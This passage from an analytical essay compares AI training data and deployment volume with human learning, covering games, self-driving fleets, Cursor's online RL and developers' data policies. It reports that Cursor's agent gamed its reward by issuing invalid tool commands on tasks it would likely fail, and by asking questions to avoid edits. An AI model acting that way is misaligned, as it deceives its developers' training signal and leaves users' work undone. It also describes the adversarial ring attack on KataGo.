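| Optic nerve, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 100 million | 20 quadrillion | 125 times as much |
| Both optic nerves, scaled from guinea pigs (LessWrong post) | 12 million | 2.4 quadrillion | 15 times as much |
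| Optic nerve (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 200 trillion | about the same |
| Visual cortex, input layer (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 2 trillion | one 80th |
| Perception and action (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 2 billion | one 80,000th |

In a better-known calculation, the AI researcher Yann LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much data through the eyes as a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains. The LessWrong post points out that LeCun assumed each nerve fibre carries ten bytes a second, while the guinea pig measurements suggest about ten bits, an eighth as much. The post also accounts for both eyes seeing nearly the same scene.

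The high rates overstate what there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 600 million bits at the guinea pig rate, and nearly all of them repeat the first second. The rate of 10 bits a second may understate it, since the brain could learn from things a person never notices. Zheng and Meister doubt that this adds much. They discuss kittens that were raised among vertical stripes and whose visual cortex partly reorganized itself to match. Narrowing the expected angles from 180 degrees to 40 takes only about two bits, because log₂(180 ÷ 40) is 2.2. But the stripes are a very simple regularity. Learning how dogs look from every side, or how liquids pour, presumably takes many more bits, and nobody has measured how many.

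Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who absorbed information around the clock for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The corpus in the table contains about 20,000 gigabytes. People retain even less than they take in. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* gives that figure as its estimate for a whole language.

### Working hours

Hours are the natural measure for learning a job. I assume a career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year, or 80,000 hours. The previous section estimated that agents on OpenRouter did work in the last full week of November that would take a person 5.4 million to 27 million hours, which is equivalent to 68 to 340 careers.

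Training data for reinforcement learning can also be measured in careers. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, or less than one career. They also estimate that to spend as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, a developer would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years of continuous work, or roughly 1,100 careers.

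OpenRouter's agents would get through that many hours in three to sixteen weeks, an impressive volume even without counting rereading. But their tasks differ in usefulness from the ones Barnett and colleagues have in mind, because those can be scored by a program, and customers seldom supply a scoring program with their requests.

### Corpora and the fleet's volume

The LessWrong post lists the training corpus sizes of several open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. For frontier models, *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives only a range, from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The calculations below assume 30 trillion.

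Developers can enlarge a corpus with existing writing only up to a point. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and repetition, at about 300 trillion tokens, or ten times the assumed corpus size.

The next table converts Google's total for May 2026, which was more than 3.2 quadrillion processed tokens. The first row uses the published total, and the other two use the earlier estimates of how many of those tokens were new.

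| Google, May 2026 | Tokens in the month | Human lifetimes (200 million tokens) | Corpora (30 trillion) | Share of public text (300 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processed tokens, measured | 3.2 quadrillion | 16 million | 107 | 11 times |
| New tokens if all short chats, divided by 3.5 | 914 trillion | 4.6 million | 30 | 3 times |
| New tokens if all agents, divided by 56 | 57 trillion | 285,000 | 2 | one fifth |

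The factors of 3.5 and 56 come from OpenRouter's traffic and may not fit Google's, especially its search summaries. The last two rows therefore show how much the answer depends on the kind of traffic, and the true figure could fall outside their range.

A calculation based on OpenRouter's own traffic needs fewer assumptions from other sources. By the earlier estimates, its agentic and human keys produced about 10 trillion new tokens in the last full week of November, equal to 50,000 human lifetimes of language. At that pace, the platform would produce a training corpus's worth of new text every three weeks, and models would write a good part of it.

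The volume is large by any of these counts. Even the lowest estimate for Google is more language in a month than 285,000 people encounter before adulthood. But a training corpus already contains as much language as 150,000 people encounter in that time, and it would be surprising if the equivalent of two more corpora transformed a model already trained on one.

### A circular calculation

A fleet processes 16 million human lifetimes of language a month, but a model needs far more language than a person does to learn. Dividing 16 million by the ratio of the model's needs to the person's might seem to correct for this slower learning and show how many people's worth of learning the fleet could do.

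The division shows nothing of the kind. The gap in language data is itself the size of a corpus divided by a lifetime, so the lifetimes cancel:

(fleet's tokens ÷ lifetime) ÷ (corpus ÷ lifetime) = fleet's tokens ÷ corpus

With a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, the gap between corpus and human lifetime is a factor of 150,000. Dividing 16 million by 150,000 gives 107, the number of corpora already in the table. Patel's gap of nearly a million implies a corpus of about 200 trillion tokens. Dividing 16 million by a million gives 16, the number of those larger corpora in 3.2 quadrillion tokens. A different estimate of a human lifetime wouldn't change either answer.

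The ratio is also an imperfect measure of the sample-efficiency gap, because the model and the person end up with different skills. A pretrained model knows more law, chemistry and Portuguese than almost any 18-year-old, but it may be worse at noticing that a plan has gone wrong. Some of its corpus went into knowledge that no single person has. Nobody knows how much smaller the corpus could be if the model had to learn only what one person knows.

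A deployed model doesn't have to repeat its pretraining to learn a new job either, because it only needs to add one skill to the many it already has. So g in the formula should be the gap for learning one more skill after pretraining. The arguments about the overall gap still matter because they give clues about why models need so much data and whether the same cause would slow their later learning.

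### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

Patel thinks the overall gap is real and that developers have done little to narrow it. He thinks models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data. As evidence, he points to how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, about four months by an Epoch AI estimate. He argues that a competitor can collect data by querying a rival's model but can't copy its training tricks that way, so data must account for most of the improvement.

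Patel rejects the common reply that evolution gave people their own pretraining, arguing that the genome is too small to hold it. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, against terabytes for a frontier model. Zheng and Meister's figure is lower, at about 0.8 gigabytes (3 billion bases at two bits each), and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime. The LessWrong post takes a similar view and gives inborn curiosity as an example of what the genome might contribute.

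This explanation of the gap seems right, but if evolution gave people a better way to learn, a model that lacks it will still need more data than a person does to learn its next skill.

The LessWrong post puts more weight on what people have learned before a comparison begins. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, keys or monsters. People finished the original game in less than two minutes. When the main cues were hidden together, people took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. A program that learned by curiosity was largely unaffected when the experimenters removed the meanings of objects, because it had never relied on them.

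The post concludes that many famous comparisons set an experienced person against a network that starts from nothing. Teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours because they have already spent some 16 years learning about roads, objects and other people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agreed in a reply that this comparison is unfair and proposed a fairer one. A general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours in a car. He said that no existing program could then drive like a person, and that if one could, somebody would already have built it.

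The post conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gave 60 per cent odds that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The disagreement is partly about whether the missing ideas are ordinary or deep, and no experiment has settled that.

**Sensory data.** A text corpus contains no sights or sounds, and by the post's estimate, a child's visual data exceed it by about 15 times. Patel converts everything a person senses by adulthood into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would be hundreds of times less than a corpus. The earlier table shows how the two estimates can differ by a factor of thousands. The post's figure is based on the bits that leave the eye, while Patel's total would fit a much more compressed signal.

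Byrnes and Patel both avoid this choice by arguing that people born blind miss nearly all the visual data yet are just as intelligent as anyone else, except where sight itself matters. Byrnes adds the case of deafblind people. He recalls, but has not checked, that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of sensory data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. If so, a deafblind person becomes a competent adult on less than a 200th of the usual amount of sensory data.

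This is good evidence that people don't need large amounts of visual data to become intelligent, but weaker evidence about how little data would be enough. The only overall estimate for touch that Xie and Alanwar found dates from the 1980s and is a million bits a second. Over 12 years, that would be about as much information as the 40-trillion-token corpus. The same table lists vision at 10 million bits a second, which makes its share of sensory data about 90 per cent instead of 99. Modern measurements exist only for single nerve fibres, so the amount of sensory data a deafblind child receives remains very uncertain.

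Language can also replace some of the missing senses. Xie and Alanwar report that people born blind learn from language what animals look like, and that their knowledge mostly matches sighted people's, except on colour. This helps Byrnes's case by showing that a person can learn a good deal about how things look from a modest number of words. Byrnes also notes that a fair count would have to include the images and video developers now use in training.

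Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain is very large. The LessWrong post gives it about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and treats each one as a weight. By that crude measure, the brain is 15 times the rumoured size of one of the largest frontier models.

The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, makes it possible to work out how much size could help. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

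loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Adding weights shrinks the second term, at best to nothing, and leaves the third alone. When a developer divides its computing power optimally between weights and data, the second term is β ÷ α times the third. A model with infinitely many weights could therefore let the third term grow by a factor of 1 + β ÷ α and end up with the same loss. It would need less data by a factor of

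(1 + β ÷ α)^(1 ÷ β)

With the published values, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, this comes to about 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The law describes only one kind of network, and extending it to infinite size is speculative. But if it holds even roughly, size accounts for only about a factor of ten in a gap of at least 100,000-fold.

The post also mentions that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much text. Developers seldom do this because new text has been cheaper. If this saving and the one from size multiplied, they would reduce a 150,000-fold gap to about 4,000-fold.

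A more ambitious method is to let a program learn a model of its environment and practise inside that model. EfficientZero V2, which does this, had the equivalent of two hours of play at each of 26 Atari games. Its mean score was 2.4 times the human score, and its median was 1.3 times. But people beat every learning program in the comparison at nine of the games, mostly those that reward patient exploration. According to the post, similar methods should make language models need much less data, but use far more computation for each example.

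Byrnes argues that imagined practice should be counted. The chess program AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he considers that number important even if the program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules. People who replay a game in their heads are not taking in anything else, so imagined practice takes time they could have spent on real experience. The disagreement is about what the comparison reveals about brains. Whoever is right, imagined practice still reduces the real data needed by a developer with plenty of chips and few records, so a fleet's owner could benefit from it.

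### The gap for one further skill

Patel accepts, for the sake of argument, that pretraining merely catches up with evolution. Even then, he writes, this "doesn't explain why the marginal capabilities take so much data". By his account, a pretrained model needs at least hundreds of experts for each skill, while an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. He compares the model to a student who needs decades of courses and millions of exercises to learn to tidy up a Word document.

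These examples make a large gap plausible, but Patel doesn't measure one. The number of experts a company hires is a poor measure of the gap, because companies want a model that can handle every kind of document for every customer, and they may pay for more examples than the model needs if the extra reliability is worth the money.

The LessWrong post, however, also gives evidence that models sometimes need no more examples than people. A frontier model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, and it can work with a new programming tool as soon as it has read the documentation. The gap between the number of examples models and people need is thus very different for learning in context than for learning by training. But quick learning within a session doesn't determine how fast a fleet improves, because its copies can share only what is trained into the weights or written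 down for them to read.

Frank's work on vocabulary suggests that the gap may also widen as learning goes on. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In his model, each word is a bucket that gains a drop whenever the child hears it, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. The exponent κ is 1 if every drop is the same size and higher if later drops are bigger. The values for children were between 10.6 and 13.3.

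In the model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age raised to the power κ, so doubling the child's age multiplies the odds by 2^κ. If κ were 1, the odds would double, but with the measured values they increase at least 1,500-fold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models, a small and old type of language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ stayed close to 1, both within a single training run and across separate models trained on increasing amounts of data. The models improved with more language, but their learning didn't speed up.

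This counts against the idea that prior knowledge alone explains why people learn quickly, since the models were trained on the same kind of language and their learning didn't speed up. But it doesn't rule the idea out, because a child's brain matures during those years, and a child also sees and handles the things that words refer to. The models were also tiny, and their training text was about a millionth of a modern corpus. Frank notes that rapid learning in context does appear in models trained on vastly more data. His experiment couldn't test whether training a frontier model on a tenth job takes less data than training it on the first.

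DeepSeek's maths problems, which represent about 50,000 hours of human work, allow a rough estimate of g for one skill. Suppose a strong student practises maths for 5,000 hours to reach a similar level. If each problem counts once, the model needed about ten times as much practice as the student. If the model made 100 attempts at every problem, it would need 1,000 times as much, and with 1,000 attempts it would need 10,000 times as much. The student's hours and the equal skill are both assumptions, so the result shows only the likely range.

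The next table applies this range to the earlier example of one model on OpenRouter, where N × r was between 1,600 and 8,100. It shows the fleet's learning speed relative to one person's, so a value below 1 means the fleet learns more slowly.

| Gap for the skill (g, assumed) | Every task teaches something | One task in 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 to 810 | 8 to 41 |
| 100 | 16 to 81 | 0.8 to 4 |
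| 1,000 | 1.6 to 8 | 0.08 to 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 to 0.8 | 0.008 to 0.04 |

At a gap of 10, the fleet could learn a two-year job in three weeks to three months, even if 19 of every 20 tasks were wasted. At a gap of 1,000, it would again be slower than a single trainee.

Which row applies may depend on whether the developer can repeat a customer's task. A deployed agent usually does a job once. If the developer can rebuild the job in the data centre, with the same files and the same test of success, a model can attempt it a hundred times and the lower gap applies. If the developer has only a transcript, the hundred attempts have to come from a hundred customers. A model would probably learn more from a hundred different jobs than from a hundred attempts at the same one, so this comparison somewhat understates the value of the transcripts.

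## Systems that have already learned from more than a lifetime

Several developers have already tried what the formula describes, giving a slow learner far more experience than any person could gather. The learner improved each time, but by very different amounts. The oldest examples are game-playing programs, and the most closely watched are self-driving cars. Cursor, a programming tool whose maker trains its models on how users respond to them, is the closest to office work.

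### Games

Between 2017 and 2019, three programs reached or passed the level of top human players, mostly by playing against copies of themselves. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero for the board game Go and AlphaStar for StarCraft II, a war game played in real time. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and no human games. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2017 that its first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after the full three days it won all 100 games against that version. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games.

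Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2019 that they first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 games between strong human players, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked players. Copies then played one another for 44 days. The paper gives no total for this stage, but its training speeds imply about 13,300 years of play (12 groups of machines, each producing some 25,000 new steps a second, at 0.37 seconds of game time a step). This stage used about 700 times as much play as the imitation stage and raised AlphaStar above 99.8 per cent of ranked players.

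OpenAI estimated that OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none in a restricted version that included only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

The table compares these totals with a professional's, assuming eight hours of practice a day for ten years. That comes to 3.3 years of continuous play, or about 18,000 games of Go at an assumed five a day.

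| Program | Practice | Status | Multiple of the professional's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, until it passed the 2016 version | about 2.5 million games | estimated | 130 |
| AlphaGo Zero, whole second run | 29 million games | measured | 1,600 |
| AlphaStar, play between copies | 13,300 years | estimated | 4,000 |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | measured | 13,500 |

These multiples are rough values of g, the sample-efficiency gap for one skill, and they fall on both sides of the 1,000 assumed earlier. The comparison is partly unfair because the programs lacked a person's general experience of the world. AlphaStar's total covers 12 agents trained at once, so a single agent saw about 1,100 years of play, or 330 times the professional's practice. AlphaGo Zero's multiple makes it look more sample-efficient than it was, because the table counts only finished games and leaves out the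 1,600 simulations the program ran before every move.

DeepMind and OpenAI could accept such gaps because they needed only computing power to generate more experience. They could start a game from the same position as often as they liked, run thousands of games at once and lose nearly all of them without harm. The rules determined the winner, so nobody had to grade the play. A copy of the program was also a suitable opponent at every stage, since it improved at the same pace.

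A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes and involves some 20,000 decisions, so it is hard to tell from the final result which decisions helped. OpenAI therefore also rewarded its program during the game, for example for collecting gold and killing opponents. It could do this because the game software keeps an exact record of both.

People still found weaknesses in these systems. In January 2019 the professional player Grzegorz Komincz beat an early AlphaStar that had won all ten of its previous matches against him and another professional. He kept flying a few units to the edge of its base, and each time the program turned its whole army back to meet them, which gave him time to build a stronger army. When OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for a few days, the program won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, but 29 teams won the other 42, so some beat it more than once.

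DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a public Go program that learns in a similar way. In 2023 they reported an attack that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games, even at settings where it was far stronger than any person. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the stones. A strong amateur learned the attack and beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, but probably very few contained such a ring, because neither side gained by building one.

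### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car can't replay a real street, and its failures can kill people. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo. Waymo (2026) put the total through March at a little over 220 million, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

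Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers while the driver watches and remains responsible. Assisted driving has covered more than 27.5 billion kilometres, or about 17 billion miles, according to a Tesla statement carried in November by 新浪汽车 (Sina Auto, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis passed 10 million autonomous miles in early December 2026, Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, though Tesla didn't say whether the total includes miles with a human supervisor on board. In early September, Tesla had counted 1 million miles without a supervisor on board, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*.

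The next table assumes that a learner practises for 50 hours at 25 miles an hour, or 1,250 miles, and that a lifetime of driving is 850,000 miles. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reports that Waymo assumes the same lifetime figure in its own comparisons.

| Fleet | Miles reported | Learners' practice | Lifetimes of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, no driver, June 2026 | 271 million | 217,000 | 319 |
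| Tesla customers, supervised, November 2026 | 17 billion | 13.7 million | 20,000 |
| Tesla robotaxis, December 2026 | 10 million | 8,000 | 12 |

Waymo's cars could drive alone before they had covered all those miles. Kothari notes that Waymo's first 10 million autonomous miles took ten years and the next 10 million only one. It opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, after roughly 20 million miles of practice. Even without counting simulation, the cars had practiced 16,000 times as much as the learner does to be able to drive in one well-mapped area.

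According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of five metropolitan areas. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, which works out from the published differences at about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

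Waymo says it now gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). About 357,000 a week were in California in September, where nearly half of its miles carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Empty miles are bad for revenue, but they are almost as useful for learning as miles with a passenger, since the car meets the same traffic.

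### Finding the rare events

A good driver learns little from most miles, so a large fleet is valuable mainly because it encounters unusual situations often enough to study them. Waymo's fleet drives nearly 4 million miles a week, so it encounters an event that occurs once in a million miles about four times a week. The average person would encounter such an event less than once in a lifetime of driving. Even an event that occurs once in 100 million miles happens to the fleet about twice a year.

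Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company finds these events among the ordinary miles and learns from them. A separate AI system, the Critic, reviews the driving and flags anything undesirable, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. Riders and residents also send in complaints. Engineers extract the relevant recordings, other software labels what is in them, and Waymo retrains its models. The new version must pass simulation tests and a safety review before it reaches the road.

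A game can be reset exactly and played again, and simulation partly makes this possible for driving. In Waymo's simulator, the other cars react to what its own car does, whereas in a replayed recording they would repeat their original movements. A model can therefore brake or swerve in the same near miss many times, and the simulator shows what follows. Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles, but it still says there is no substitute for real miles without a driver, because a simulator or a human supervisor may prevent a failure that would otherwise have happened.

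Road construction shows how hard some rare events are to learn. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of freeway testing. Sataua reports that incidents around construction zones led to a restriction in May 2026. Waymo made corrections and gradually restored the rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. Six days later the state barred Waymo from freeways, citing that incident and a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

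Waymo says nobody was hurt in the latest incidents, and a fleet can have a good safety record despite a persistent fault like this. The human benchmark in Waymo's data doesn't cover freeways at all. But the fault remained after a correction aimed directly at it, even though the fleet had more than 300 lifetimes of driving experience. Construction zones are probably hard to correct for because each is laid out differently, so a model that has learned one closure may still misread the next. Three cars entering the same closure also illustrate a drawback of sharing what copies learn, since every copy then has the same gaps in its learning.

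Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns in Sataua's article that Waymo's software keeps changing, so older miles may be a poor guide to the current version. He also points out that remote staff help cars that run into trouble. The fleet's record therefore includes some human judgement.

### More miles, less autonomy

Tesla's customers have driven about 63 times as many miles with its system as Waymo's cars have driven on their own, but Tesla's driverless service is younger and much smaller than Waymo's. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites a February estimate of one Tesla robotaxi crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate. The estimate is based on only 14 crashes, and the service has grown a great deal since then.

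Tesla's figures for its customers look much better. Teslarati reports 830 major collisions in 4.39 billion supervised miles, or one every 5.3 million miles, against a US average of one every 660,000. These figures measure the car and an attentive driver together, not how well the car would do alone. Tesla acknowledges that its US average depends on assumptions about data collected differently. It prefers a comparison with manually driven Teslas, but those cars also lack a second driver ready to correct mistakes.

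Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that safety is getting worse. He finds in federal reports that crashes with airbag deployments during supervised driving more than doubled in a year, and he thinks they grew faster than the miles driven. The share of miles driven on city streets also rose from 36 to 42 per cent, so some of the increase may come from harder driving.

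Waymo and Tesla differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of mileage. Waymo uses laser and radar sensors and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. The computer in a car also limits the size of the model. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each, so part of what a larger model could learn from 17 billion miles may not fit. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that miles alone don't produce a driverless car. A supervised mile can be useful when the driver takes over, because that marks a probable mistake, but then no one sees what the car would have done next.

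### Code completion

Cursor Tab shows its predictions as suggestions, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles more than 400 million requests a day. A programmer who triggered it 10,000 times a working day, 250 days a year, for 40 years would make 100 million requests, so Cursor's users supply about four careers' worth every day.

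Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns these occasions into training. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If users will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The reward is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion when p is above that threshold and otherwise to show nothing. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on follow-up suggestions elsewhere in the code.

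The method requires data from the current version of the model, because the calculation depends on how likely that version was to make each suggestion. Each time the weights change, Cursor therefore has to release the new version to users and collect new responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, each round covers 25 to 33 million requests.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before, and most of the gain came from leaving out bad ones. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. That makes the tool less distracting, but a colleague watching one programmer might well learn as much in a few days.

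### An agent that learns from its users

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its programming agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests whether the new version has lost any abilities, and releases it if the tests go well.

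Billions of tokens may contain fewer episodes than one might expect. If Cursor counts processed tokens, 5 billion would be only about 500 conversations of the average length for agentic use on OpenRouter, or many thousands of short ones. Cursor calls the reward noisy and says it needs large batches to see progress.

In a trial that randomly assigned users to the old or new version of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. These are small gains on a model that had already practised extensively in simulated coding tasks. They would matter more if they kept accumulating every few hours, but the published results don't show that they do.

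Training on live use also rewarded two bad habits in Cursor's agent. The first was issuing invalid commands to its tools. Cursor had been discarding sessions that contained such commands, so the agent could avoid a penalty by issuing one on a task it would probably fail. Training made these commands more common until Cursor began counting them as failures. The second habit, which was harder to spot, was asking the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the agent's edits, so asking a question avoided any penalty. The agent made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

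In both cases, more data would only have strengthened the habit. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users at least expose such tricks, because people who want their work done will complain. This is plausible for a broken command, but less reassuring for work whose faults the user can't see.

Cursor still trains its models on synthetic tasks as well as live use. According to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, the company trained the later Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass. Such tasks are easy to repeat, but Cursor also wants real users' responses because users are harder to imitate.

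### Which conditions each case met

The table compares these cases with general office work, such as preparing budgets, managing projects or negotiating with suppliers. The last column is a judgement about typical tasks, and individual tasks will differ.

| Condition | Games | Self-driving cars | Cursor Tab | Composer | General office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal each time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
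| Clear result | Yes | For crashes and violations | Yes | Partly | Often not |
| Time until the result | Up to about an hour | Usually seconds | Seconds | Usually within an hour | Days to years |
| Exact replay | Yes | Only in simulation | No | The computer, but not the user | Rarely |
| Cheap failures | Yes | Only in simulation | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Developer has the records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not |

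Cursor Tab improved without replay, so developers can do without it when millions of people give quick feedback on the same kind of decision. Composer had slower and less direct feedback on more varied work, and its measured gains were smaller. Replay becomes more important as feedback gets scarcer. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* uses the need for replay to explain why agents have been slow to master ordinary websites. It is easy to check whether an order went through, but a shop would soon block a thousand agents trying the same checkout.

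An annual budget has neither advantage. A finance department prepares only one a year, and the company's circumstances change between budgets. If the forecast turns out wrong, the cause may be the model's reasoning, a manager's late change or a customer's bankruptcy, and nobody can rerun the year to find out. Some parts of the same job, such as assigning invoices to accounts, are much closer to code completion because a bookkeeper accepts or corrects each entry within minutes.

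## How much of the record developers may keep and train on

A bookkeeper who corrects an agent's invoice entries leaves a record that a model could learn from. Whether the developer can use it depends mostly on which account the bookkeeper signed in with and whose servers ran the model. A session on a personal ChatGPT account with the standard settings may end up in a training set, but the developer has normally promised not to train on sessions from an employer's account.

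### From the session to the training set

The agent's software sends instructions, files and tool results from the bookkeeper's computer to a server that runs the model. If another company operates the server, the developer may never see the session, even if it keeps the model's weights secret. For example, Amazon sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service, where Amazon rather than Anthropic processes the customer's data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Any logs that Anthropic requires for its strongest models stay in Amazon's cloud.

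Developers do not keep every session that reaches them. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved business customers zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer stores neither the prompt nor the answer once it has replied. The developer then has no record of the session to train on, even if the customer later agrees to training.

Without such an agreement, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. Thirty days is long enough for a system like Cursor's, which retrains within hours. But it is too short to learn from the results of an annual budget, which arrive long after the developer has deleted the record.

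Developers may not train on every record they are allowed to store. Business contracts usually forbid training unless the customer agrees, so a developer might hold a month of a bank's traffic without being allowed to train on any of it.

Consumers' records are easier to use, but users can withhold them. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI lets people turn off training for ChatGPT and Codex, and excludes temporary chats whatever the setting. Anthropic also excludes conversations that the user has deleted. Even if someone has turned training off, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if they give a reply in it a thumbs down. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), such feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats.

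The developer then removes personal data. According to its *How do you use personal data in model training*, Anthropic detaches chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive details. OpenAI (2025) describes a filter designed to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. These steps protect users but make the records somewhat less useful for training. If the supplier's name and account number are obscured, the record of an invoice dispute may no longer show why the bookkeeper's correction was right. Detaching the user's ID may also make it harder to connect a session on Monday with the same user's complaint about the result on Thursday.

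Quality filtering comes last and removes spam, duplicates and broken sessions. The developers don't publish how much they discard here. Filtering can also distort the remaining data, as it did when Cursor discarded sessions with invalid commands.

### The rules by company

The table covers five companies, including GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft and sells the programming assistant Copilot, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

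| Company | Consumer accounts | Business accounts | API | Date of the rule or latest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer opts in | No training unless the customer opts in | API rule since March 2023 |
| Anthropic | Trains if the user allows it; keeps those chats for five years, others for 30 days | No training without permission | No training without permission | Consumer rule since October 2025 |
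| Google | Trains while the "Keep activity" setting is on; keeps chats for 18 months by default | No training outside the customer's own organization without permission | May use unpaid traffic, but not paid traffic | Consumer notice updated October 2026 |
| GitHub | Trains on Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ unless the user opts out | No training on Copilot Business or Enterprise | Not covered | Since April 24, 2026 |
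| DeepSeek | Trains on users' input, with an opt-out; keeps it while the account exists | No separate rule | Unclear | Privacy policy updated February 2026 |

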